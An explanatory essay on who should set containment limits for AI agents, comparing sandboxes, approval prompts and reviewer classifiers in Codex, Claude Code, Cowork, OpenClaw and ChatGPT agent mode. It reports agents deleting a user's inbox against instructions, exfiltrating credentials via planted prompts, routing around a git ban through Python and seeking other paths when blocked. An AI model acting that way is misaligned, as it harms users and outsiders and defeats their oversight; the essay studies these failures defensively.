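# Who should set the limits on what an AI agent can reach: the vendor or the user

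## What a containment boundary is and who can set it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions. Besides replying to questions as a chatbot does, it can run commands, edit files, send messages and use online services that belong to other people. Whoever runs an agent has to give it access to do these things, and that access also lets it do damage if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. A containment boundary is an enforced limit on the files, networks, credentials and systems an agent can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. People disagree about who should set that limit. It could be the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes and distributes the agent, or the user, meaning the person or organisation that runs it.

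### How an agent acts and why it needs access

The language model inside an agent produces only text. The software around it, which *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) calls the harness, keeps track of the work and gives the model a set of tools. Each tool performs one kind of action, such as reading a file or running a terminal command. The model requests a tool and the tool carries out the action, so the model never touches the machine directly, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains. Because every action starts with a request, other software can inspect the request and refuse it, or run the action somewhere it will do little harm.

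An agent with very little access is safe but not very useful. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a more restricted agent, a Claude chat product that runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The possible damage is minimal, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's files.

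Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project on her laptop. The agent has to read the code, change it, run the tests and perhaps download a library. A file in her home folder holds the credentials for her employer's cloud account, and anyone who has them can start servers and read or delete databases. The agent doesn't need them to fix the bug, but it runs under her login, so it can normally open any file she can.

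Anthropic tested almost exactly this case in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. Credentials can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

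### Instructions, approval prompts and enforced boundaries

Users can restrain an agent in several ways, and it is easy to mistake a weak restraint for a strong one. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, did so publicly in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. According to her account, reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent deleted hundreds of emails. (Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox.) She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes.

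Yue's own explanation was compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software compresses the earlier part. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. She was not certain that this was the only cause. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one.

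Either way, an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws this lesson from the same incident. Yue's request was a small part of the text the model was given, and according to her, no software between the model and the mailbox blocked deletions until she agreed. If the agent could have reached her mailbox only through a connection that could read mail but not delete it, the emails would still be there even if compaction had wiped out every instruction she ever gave. Anthropic likewise writes in its coding agent's documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the surrounding software allows.

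An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A typical prompt shows a command, a short description such as "Run the test suite", and a choice between allowing it once, allowing it from now on, and refusing. Unlike Yue's sentence, this is a real control, because the software holds the command back until someone answers. But users become less attentive as they answer more prompts, which is called approval fatigue. A developer who has clicked "yes" thirty times in an afternoon may well click it again on the command that opens her cloud credentials. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), fixed rules and technical isolation can give the same result every time, while human review and checks by another model add a decision that can vary.

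The enforced boundary is usually a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. It is enforced by the operating system or by a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which defines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask to go further. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a lecture at UT Austin, reduces this to two questions for any permission system: what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

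A rule that blocks commands by their wording is not a containment boundary. A user can forbid any command that begins with "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, but as UT Austin points out, that rule does not stop a script that deletes the same files. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on the version-control command git by reaching the same functions through a Python script. Rules about wording are still useful against accidents. A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system blocks access to the file no matter which program tries to open it or how the agent worded the command.

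A containment boundary may not cover every way an agent can read a file. The built-in sandbox of Anthropic's coding agent restricts the commands the agent runs, but the agent's separate file-reading tool needs its own rule. The University of Vermont tells its users that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. If a developer blocked her credentials file only in the sandbox, the agent could still read it with the file-reading tool.

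### What a boundary covers

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much harm one could cause. It says better training has made failures less likely, while the possible harm grows with every new capability and permission. A boundary limits the possible harm, so it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how well the model behaves.

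The most obvious part of a boundary is file access. A boundary can let the agent write only inside the project folder and can hide other folders altogether. It has to check where a file really is, because operating systems let one folder contain a link to another. UT Austin gives the example of a path that appears to sit inside a project but leads to the payroll records. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about such links.

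The other half of containment is an egress control, a rule on which outside network addresses the agent may contact. Anthropic explains that both file and network limits are necessary. A hijacked agent could send out secret keys if it had no network limits, or tamper with the system to regain network access if it had no file limits. Krebs on Security cites a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, that a system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. The developer's laptop meets all three conditions as soon as the agent reads a web page. Removing any one of them closes this route to her keys.

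Egress control can limit which addresses an agent contacts without limiting what it does there. One of Anthropic's desktop agents could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload even though it was working as designed. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting permission for everything an agent can do there.

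Credentials, meaning passwords and keys, need separate treatment because an agent that has them can do damage beyond the machine it runs on. The simplest protection is to keep them out of the agent's environment so that it cannot leak them. Accounts are harder to protect. Yue lost emails from an account she had deliberately opened to the agent, and a sandbox around her computer would not have saved them. For an account, the limit that matters is what the connection permits. Anthropic remarks that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it.

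### The parties who could set it

The vendor can build a boundary into the product before anyone runs it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use under their own authority. An organisation usually acts through an administrator, who sets limits for its users. The user gives the agent its tasks. One person can hold several of these roles. In the OpenClaw case, the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Peter Steinberger among the system's developers and Yue among both its deployers and the people it harmed.

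On the developer's laptop, different parties hold these roles. Her employer is the deployer, its IT department controls the administrator's settings, and she is the user. The company that runs the cloud service owns a system the agent may visit. The employer's customers, whose records are in the cloud database, are outsiders, meaning people an agent affects who are not its vendor, deployer or user.

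The owner of a system that an agent visits has more power than the debate usually recognizes. A cloud company can let its customers create keys that are read-only or that expire, and it can cancel a key. But it often cannot tell an agent from a person. Anthropic found this on its own servers, where a request from its desktop agent looks the same as one from any other program. If the agent on the laptop uses the developer's keys to delete a database, the cloud service receives a valid request from a customer's account. A separate key with narrower permissions would help. Anthropic's desktop agent works this way, using a limited token for each session that someone can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

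A user who wants to set limits well also depends on what the vendor discloses. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which leaves him unsure how far to trust them. Most users know much less about sandboxes than an expert like Willison.

### Three questions in one

"Who should set the limits?" combines three questions that can have different answers: who chooses the agent's initial setting, who, if anyone, can change it later, and who suffers the consequences when it is wrong.

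A default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it. A product is secure by default if it ships with its protective settings switched on. An override lets a user or administrator loosen or remove a boundary. A fixed limit is a setting the user cannot change. Many arguments about vendors and users are about the difference between defaults and fixed limits. Someone who says vendors should set the limits may want only a cautious default, which a defender of user choice can accept without conceding anything. They disagree about whether an override should exist and who should control it.

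With no boundary, the agent on the laptop can read the developer's keys and send them anywhere. Whether it does depends on the model's behaviour and on the text it reads while working.

Under a protective default, the agent's commands can read most of the laptop, write only inside the project and reach no network, which is roughly how Codex starts. The commands can still open the credentials file, but they cannot send it to an attacker. The keys may still leave the laptop another way, because whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, and Anthropic warns that a sandbox does not change that. When the agent needs a new library, the download fails because the network is off. The developer can then approve an exception or switch the sandbox off. If she leaves it off, she is as exposed as she was without the default, which protected her only until it first blocked her work.

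Under a fixed limit, the agent works in a virtual machine that contains only the project. Anthropic first built its desktop agent this way, and no component could grant an exception, though users still chose which folder to share. The agent could not follow a planted instruction to send the keys, because the machine does not contain them. But the agent also cannot reach the live cloud database, and the developer cannot give it access. If the bug appears only when the program uses that database, she has to do that part of the work by hand or find a less restrictive agent. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often the limit blocks real work and how bad the leaks it prevents would be.

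A limit can also be fixed for users but optional for their administrator. An administrator at the University of Vermont can forbid the agent to read a given folder, and users there cannot lift the ban. Users can, however, widen the file rules of the same product's sandbox. So "the vendor lets users decide" may be true of one setting in a product and false of another.

The remaining issue is who bears the losses. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asks whether the user or the product's developer is responsible for the OpenClaw incident, and quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on companies that escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it". Yue's case was mild in this respect, since she chose the setup and bore most of the loss herself. An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders rather than on the decision-maker. If the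 developer using the agent switches off the sandbox to save ten minutes and the keys leak, her employer may pay for the stolen computing time, but customers whose records were in the database could also be harmed, and they had no say in the default or the override.

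## Who sets the limits in current agents

Vendors split this decision with users in different ways. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts inside a sandbox that the user can switch off. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with no sandbox, and a second AI model reviews its actions. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs its code in a virtual machine, while OpenClaw runs commands directly on its owner's computer without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode works in a remote browser, and in mid-2026 users had no permission settings for that browser.

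### Codex starts in a sandbox that the user can remove

Suppose the developer with cloud credentials on her laptop opens her project in Codex. If the folder is under version control, so that she can restore earlier versions of her files, Codex recommends a preset that lets it edit files there and run commands without asking. It needs her approval to edit files anywhere else or use the network. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode. These were the defaults in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Even inside the project, a few folders stay read-only, including those that hold the version history and Codex's own settings.

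She can loosen this boundary in small steps by approving a single action or naming another folder that Codex may write to. She can also turn on network access with one line in a settings file. The filter that restricts commands to a list of addresses is a separate feature and is off by default. Unless she turns it on too, commands can contact any outside address, and the network limit no longer keeps her credentials on the laptop.

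Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. According to OpenAI, users of the Codex app select it from a menu under the chat box. On the command line, they type "--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox" or its short form, "--yolo". OpenAI labels the combination an elevated risk and "not recommended". Full access also switches Codex's web search from a stored index of pages to live pages, which makes the agent more likely to read planted instructions.

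OpenAI does suggest giving Codex full access in one situation, when it runs inside a container (a sealed-off environment) where its own sandbox may not work. OpenAI tells users in this situation to set up the container to provide the isolation and then turn the sandbox off. A limit fixed by the vendor would take this option away from users who have already isolated the agent themselves.

Users can also tighten the limits. Codex's newer permission profiles let the developer write a rule that stops commands from opening the folder that holds her keys. These profiles were still in beta when OpenAI's *Permissions* described them in July 2026.

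OpenAI sets more of the limits when the agent runs on OpenAI's own machines. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and these cannot reach the user's computer. The user's keys are available while the container installs software, but the system removes them before the agent starts work. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

By default, the user answers Codex's approval requests. She can hand them to a reviewing model instead, but that model reviews only actions that already need approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox. Everything inside the sandbox runs without review.

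### Claude Code starts with a reviewer and no sandbox

Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts as its main defence. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic writes that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and the company responded with a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presented the sandbox as a feature that users could choose to turn on.

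The sandbox is still off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, and a user turns it on by typing "/sandbox" during a session. Anthropic has also written that the sandbox denies network access by default, but this applies only once someone has turned it on.

A user who does turn on Claude Code's sandbox still has several gaps to close. Commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders she has added, and the list of permitted network addresses starts empty. But commands can read almost everything on the computer, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name the files herself. On Windows, the sandbox runs only inside a Linux subsystem. If the sandbox cannot start because the platform is unsupported or a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands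 without it.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or the reviewing model approves the retry, or it runs without approval. A setting called strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

For someone who never types "/sandbox", the main protection is the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. Until recently, the default was to ask the user. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.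 Anthropic also said in October that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans.

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes over most of the user's reviewing. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, but ignores very broad permissions. It then allows read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier's long standing list of things to block includes sending sensitive data to outside addresses, running code straight from a download, deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing live production systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user cannot change those numbers.

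The user can overrule some blocks by naming the exact action she wants, but not blocks for data theft, which Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve. To go ahead anyway, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic writes the basic rules for auto mode's reviewer, a classifier, and users and administrators can adjust many of them. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case sessions start by asking the user for approval again. But Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and if the reviewer misclassifies an upload of the developer's keys as routine work, the operating system will not stop the command. In Codex, the sandbox is the first check on a mistaken command. Claude Code users can have both the reviewer and a sandbox, but they have to add the sandbox themselves.

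A user can also remove the reviewer by starting Claude Code in bypass mode with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions". The first time, she must accept a dialog taking responsibility for actions run without permission checks, or the program exits. Once she accepts, later sessions skip the dialog. Anthropic advises using this mode only inside an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. It reported that 25% of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode as of June 2026. Auto mode has since become the default, and the share may have fallen because auto mode gives users another way to avoid prompts.

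Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally asks before it deletes certain critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, it refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. Users can remove this limit too. In recent versions, the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS lets those deletions run without a prompt. Anthropic tells users to set it only where losing everything would be acceptable.

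Anthropic does decide who may loosen the limits. A developer can remove her own protection, but a stranger whose project she downloads from the internet cannot remove it for her. The project can contain its own Claude Code settings, but those settings cannot start a session in auto mode or bypass mode.

### Claude Cowork and ChatGPT's agent mode fix more in advance

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work and does not expect the typical user to judge whether a terminal command is safe. The product therefore runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine can access only a folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. Cowork can open shared files for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. The code cannot reach the developer's credentials unless she shares the folder that holds them.

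Originally, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that directs the work and handles conversation with the user outside, but code still runs inside. It considers the reduction in security minimal, because the machine still controls what that code can reach. Anthropic also moved out local connectors, which are small programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, and now treats them like any other program a user might install. Moving the connectors matters more for the user's choices, since each one she adds can give the agent a route to the computer that bypasses the virtual machine.

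Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found it easier to grant Cowork access to files than to revoke it. They tested five commercial agents from late May to early June, using a fresh account for each. They granted each agent a few permissions, gave it tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke those permissions. Once they had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened, contrary to what Cowork's permission request had suggested. As far as they could determine, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

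ChatGPT's agent mode gave users even less say. In this mode, the model controls a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner could not set permissions for it or approve or refuse its actions. For example, the agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail outside the remote browser. A remote browser keeps the agent away from the credentials file on the developer's laptop but, like a sandbox, does not protect an email account that the agent can open.

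ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked for explicit approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve anything in advance. OpenAI had therefore made the decision for the user in both modes, even though one asked for approval constantly and the other never did.

A permission setting may also not do what the user expects. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three choices for each connected service: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log recorded the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner, who reported the behaviour to Anthropic, reproduced it at least three times in June and July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who wanted to decide each time had no setting that would make Claude ask.

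### OpenClaw leaves the limits to its owner

OpenClaw's developers assume that one trusted person runs the agent on their own machine. As of May 2026, the agent ran commands on that machine without asking for approval unless the owner tightened the settings. OpenClaw describes this as a deliberate choice about ease of use, "not a vulnerability by itself". On the developer's work laptop, these defaults would not restrict the agent's access to her credentials.

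The project's security guide acknowledges that there is no "perfectly secure" setup and advises readers to start with the smallest access that works, then widen it as they gain confidence. But commands have wide access by default, which owners can then narrow, so the advice only helps owners who read and follow it.

OpenClaw's guide provides a cautious configuration that owners can copy. It blocks the agent from running commands or using file and automation tools, and accepts connections only from the same computer. The owner then switches tools back on for the agents she trusts. The command "openclaw security audit" checks for risky settings. An automatic repair option fixes some of them, for instance by closing chat groups that anyone can use to instruct the agent and by tightening permissions on its files. The guide does not list turning on approval prompts among these repairs. The audit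 flags unrestricted command access as a general warning rather than an error, because the developers chose it as the default.

This view of responsibility also affects which bug reports the project accepts. If someone shows that planted text can steer the agent, but the attack does not get past a login, a sandbox or another documented barrier, the developers usually close the report without action, because they consider the owner responsible for putting such a barrier in place. OpenClaw does keep some protective defaults for outside connections. For example, it does not automatically approve new devices that ask to join, even on a network the owner trusts, unless she has listed it.

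### The five products compared

The products differ most in what a user can't change.

| Agent and date of settings | Fixed for the user | Default | How the user loosens it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer (May 2026) | No part of the sandbox | Sandbox on; writes only in the project; network off; user approves exceptions | Approves an action, edits the settings or chooses full access | "Dangerously" in the option's name; "not recommended" in the documentation |
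| Claude Code (October–November 2026) | Downloaded projects cannot start auto or bypass mode; number of blocks before auto mode returns to prompts | Sandbox off; a second model reviews most risky actions | Adds permission rules or starts in bypass mode | One-time dialog in which the user accepts responsibility |
| Claude Cowork (mid-2026) | Code runs in a virtual machine | Code sees only the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder | Shares more folders or adds connectors | Permission request before deleting files, with a misleading account of when access ends |
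| OpenClaw (May 2026) | Little; the owner controls the configuration | Commands run on the owner's machine without prompts | Already open; the owner has to tighten it | Security guide and an optional audit |
| ChatGPT agent mode (May–June 2026) | Remote browser with no user permission settings | Acts without asking for permission | No setting to loosen or tighten | Not covered in Michael and Roesner's tests |

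Administrators can take some of these choices away from their users, for example by requiring Claude Code's sandbox or forbidding full access in Codex.

### How common these arrangements are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation, company blogs and incident reports. Sixteen let someone configure what the agent can reach, such as folders, tools or network addresses. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let someone write rules for its behaviour. Most combine several of these controls.

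A product counts as having a given kind of control if it ships at least one mechanism of that kind, even if the mechanism is off by default. Claude Code, for example, counts as having a configurable boundary although its sandbox starts switched off. The figure of 16 is therefore an upper limit on the number of products that protect a user who changes nothing.

Wang and colleagues also sorted products by what they allow by default. They classified Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which asks the user to trust each folder, as closed. They classified Claude Code, which at the time still asked before running commands, as partly open, and Aider, a free coding agent that had no sandbox, as fully open. They classified OpenClaw as mixed, with some layers closed, which is hard to reconcile with the project's own statement that commands run without prompts by default.

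Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults. This is weaker evidence for closed defaults than it sounds, because their open category also includes modes that a user selects, such as Cursor's Auto-Run. They name one incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and trace it to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent too much access. The vendor may have set that configuration as the default, or someone may have chosen it later.

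They also argued that the industry had settled on human control. No product in their survey relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and none used what they call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request. Claude Code has since moved a long way in that direction. Its classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and it has been on by default since August. People still write rules and handle repeated blocks, but they no longer make most individual decisions.

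Michael and Roesner found a similar gap between the available options. Four of the five agents they studied at least sometimes asked the user for decisions, and the usual alternative to frequent prompts was an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or adjust. Codex gave users more control over the reviewer than the Claude chatbot did, because its reviewer was off by default and users could disable it at any time. But it applied to every tool in a session, so the developer could not let it review network requests while keeping decisions about her email for herself.

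Permissions also tend to grow. In most of the products that Wang and colleagues studied, a user could widen the agent's access during a session but not easily narrow it. Each click on "always allow" adds a standing permission, and few products show how many have built up. A user may approve each one without a clear idea of the total, and after a month the agent may have access that neither she nor the vendor would have chosen at the start.

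How well a limit holds depends partly on who writes it. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary users mostly write their rules in plain language, in files that the model reads and is supposed to follow. Developers and administrators write settings that separate software enforces. Five of the 14 products with written rules relied at least partly on the model's compliance, which planted text can undermine. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its users set the rules, even though the agent can ignore the kind of rules most users know how to write.

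## The argument for letting users decide

People who want users to set an agent's limits usually have several reasons at once. "User" here means whoever runs the agent, including an organisation. The argument has five premises:

1. The right limit depends on the task, the data and how much risk the user will tolerate.
2. The user knows these things better than the vendor does.
3. The user bears most of the loss when the limit is wrong.
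4. Limits that are too tight destroy much of an agent's value and push people to switch protection off.
5. People are entitled to run what they choose on their own machines.

The conclusion is that the user should set the limit. Most of the premises are predictions that agents will do more good and less damage if users choose. The claim about people's own machines is moral, and someone could accept it while believing that users choose badly.

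### Different tasks need different limits

Michael and Roesner imagine a vendor's rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. Under this rule, the agent can't complete a booking for a woman who uses a small specialist service, and it may give an airline the passport details of a man who never wants an agent to share them. Loosening the rule for her would expose him further, and tightening it for him would stop the agent from booking her any flight. Michael and Roesner conclude that agents need rules that differ from user to user. Some well-known research designs don't allow for such differences. For example, CaMeL, a system built to resist prompt injection, fixes its security policy in its architecture, and nobody has yet extended it to individual users.

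File access has the same problem, because confining an agent to its project folder is too restrictive for some tasks and not restrictive enough for others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them. About 42% of the cases with actual harm or a working attack involved files outside the project folder, which is a reason to confine agents to it. But ordinary work often requires access to files elsewhere: programs read settings from the user's home folder, package managers install software in shared locations, and some people work on several projects together. Confinement also doesn't protect files inside the project, where agents have overwritten credential files and discarded unsaved work.

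Zhong and colleagues conclude that fixed policies chosen in advance don't suit agents. This is a problem for limits set by users too, since users can't predict every file a task will need any better than vendors can. Their prototype, YoloFS, sets the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and asks about a sensitive file only when the agent tries to open it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before (99% of the time) and needed fewer answers from the user. The variety of tasks is therefore a good reason to let someone adjust the limits during the work, but it doesn't show whether that should be the user or the vendor.

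The argument for letting users decide assumes that the right limits differ from user to user. That is true of most limits, but some of the most important ones vary very little. Hardly anyone wants an agent to erase their home folder or send their cloud keys to a stranger, so a vendor's rule against either would suit almost everyone.

### What users know and what vendors know

Wang and colleagues give five reasons why agents can't do without human decisions:

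- **Requests are imprecise.** "Fix this bug" doesn't tell an agent whether it may change the database. "Read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has planted in the file.
- **Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head.** No model can recover it, however capable. They cite an experiment on vague programming tasks in which letting agents ask questions improved success by up to 74%.
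- **A model that reviews an agent is open to attack itself.** The planted text that fools the agent may fool the reviewer as well.
- **Direct rules are more reliable than guesses.** A computer can check exactly whether a file is in the project folder. Whether reading the system's password file is "relevant" to a bug is a matter of judgment.
- **The industry kept people involved.** This reason is weaker since Claude Code made its automatic reviewer the default.

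These reasons compare people with AI judges, not users with vendors, so only some of them support user control. A vendor's employee can write a rule that is just as direct and checkable as a user's. But the point about missing information still applies, and it may be even stronger against vendors. An AI reviewer has at least read the user's request, while the vendor wrote its rule months earlier for users it didn't know.

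But users can know what they want from an agent without knowing which limit will get it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a developer whose agent compiles a project with the standard command "cargo build". One of the project's components is malicious, and its build script reads her private login key and changes her terminal's settings. The approval prompt shows only a routine build command, and nothing she knows about her purpose or her data would make her refuse it. A vendor that has studied many such attacks may know more about the danger.

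Users know more than vendors about their own purposes, their data and the risks they will accept, but vendors probably know more about how agents fail. Which knowledge matters more depends on how well users judge actual access requests, and finding that out takes experiments.

The person giving the agent its tasks may also be the wrong person to set its limits. Michael and Roesner mention customer-service agents, which serve many people with conflicting aims. If each customer could set the agent's permissions, a dishonest customer could use it to harm the company or other customers. The company knows which limits it needs, and some of them have to apply to its users.

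### Who bears the loss

In many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the person running the agent bore the loss, as Summer Yue did. Agents wiped whole drives and deleted personal documents. Among the cases that involved harm or a working attack, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deleted files and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users could not fully recover what they had lost. A user who could lose her own files has a strong reason to set limits carefully, whereas a vendor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

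This evidence can't show that users bear *most* of the loss. The reports came largely from software issue pages, social media and product forums, where people tend to describe what happened to them. The study also covered only files, so it would miss an agent that harmed somebody through an online account. And when a company key leaks, the harm can quickly spread from the user to the company's customers.

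People also learn from a loss only if they notice it. In the reports that recorded whether and when users noticed the harm, 10% discovered it later and 8% never did, typically because an attack had silently copied their credentials. The premise that users learn from their losses is plausible for deleted files but doubtful for leaked secrets. Testing it properly requires cases in which agents harmed outsiders.

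### What people do when limits are too tight

Interruptions make an agent much less useful. Willison says that Claude Code without approval prompts "feels like a completely different product", because he can do something else while it works on a hard problem. He said this in a talk where he also explained why people should never use that mode.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe Codex's use inside OpenAI with an illustrative 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Without a reviewing model, the other 720 would each have stopped to wait for a person. The model approved 713 of them and refused seven. If it was right, about 99% of the interruptions would have held up harmless work.

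Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users loosen the limits by switching to full access or writing rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" at OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which lets it do almost anything. One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals off.

Anthropic found similar habits among Claude Code users in June 2026. Nearly half of its active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were about as permissive in practice. Both companies published their figures while promoting an automatic reviewer as the remedy, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. But Zhong and colleagues, who were not selling a reviewer, also found that automatic approval had contributed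 to 80 of their 290 reports.

Some engineers defend running agents without permission prompts. *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, from the note-taking app company Granola, argues that a developer with approval fatigue has no more protection than in bypass mode but still has to sit at the keyboard. An opposing essay, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, accepts that unrestricted coding agents have not caused a catastrophe, but calls their use a bad standard because future models will probably be more dangerous. Both can be right, because prompts that nobody reads are poor protection, but that is a reason to replace them with something better, such as a sandbox.

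Most of this evidence is about approval prompts, which interrupt people even when nothing is wrong. The smaller amount of evidence about sandboxes points the same way. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or the graphics processor, and the agent kept offering to run the command outside the sandbox until people turned it off. Zhong and colleagues also describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

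A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, warns that a sandbox can cause errors that look like unrelated bugs, such as "address already in use". Users who don't realise the sandbox caused an error can't make a sensible exception for it. The guide recommends loosening only the setting that caused the failure, which keeps the rest of the protection in place, and writing down why.

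The premise is well supported, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Users can switch off a limit only if the vendor lets them. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but it makes the agent less useful and may drive users to a less restrictive product. Vendors can also reduce the friction without handing over the decision. With the automatic reviewer, Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The friction from tight limits is therefore a reason to make them fit better, whoever sets them.

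### The right to run what you choose

The moral case for user control doesn't require users to choose well. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. One of his examples is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and then let him decide. Under this principle, a vendor could set a cautious default and give a frank warning, but could not impose a fixed limit only to protect the user from herself.

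The obvious objection is that a vendor, unlike the state, forces nobody to use what it offers. Anyone who dislikes an agent with a permanent sandbox can install OpenClaw instead. The objection holds as long as such alternatives exist, but defenders of user control worry that they may disappear.

Zittrain (2008), a legal scholar, made this argument about personal computers and the internet. He called them "generative" because anyone could build things on them that their makers had not foreseen. He feared that some people would abuse this openness and the rest would then demand locked-down devices. According to CircleID's *Do We Need Two Internets*, he saw great danger in programmers having to register with companies like Apple, or get Microsoft's approval, before their software could run. A company that approves software for safety can also withhold approval to keep out a competitor.

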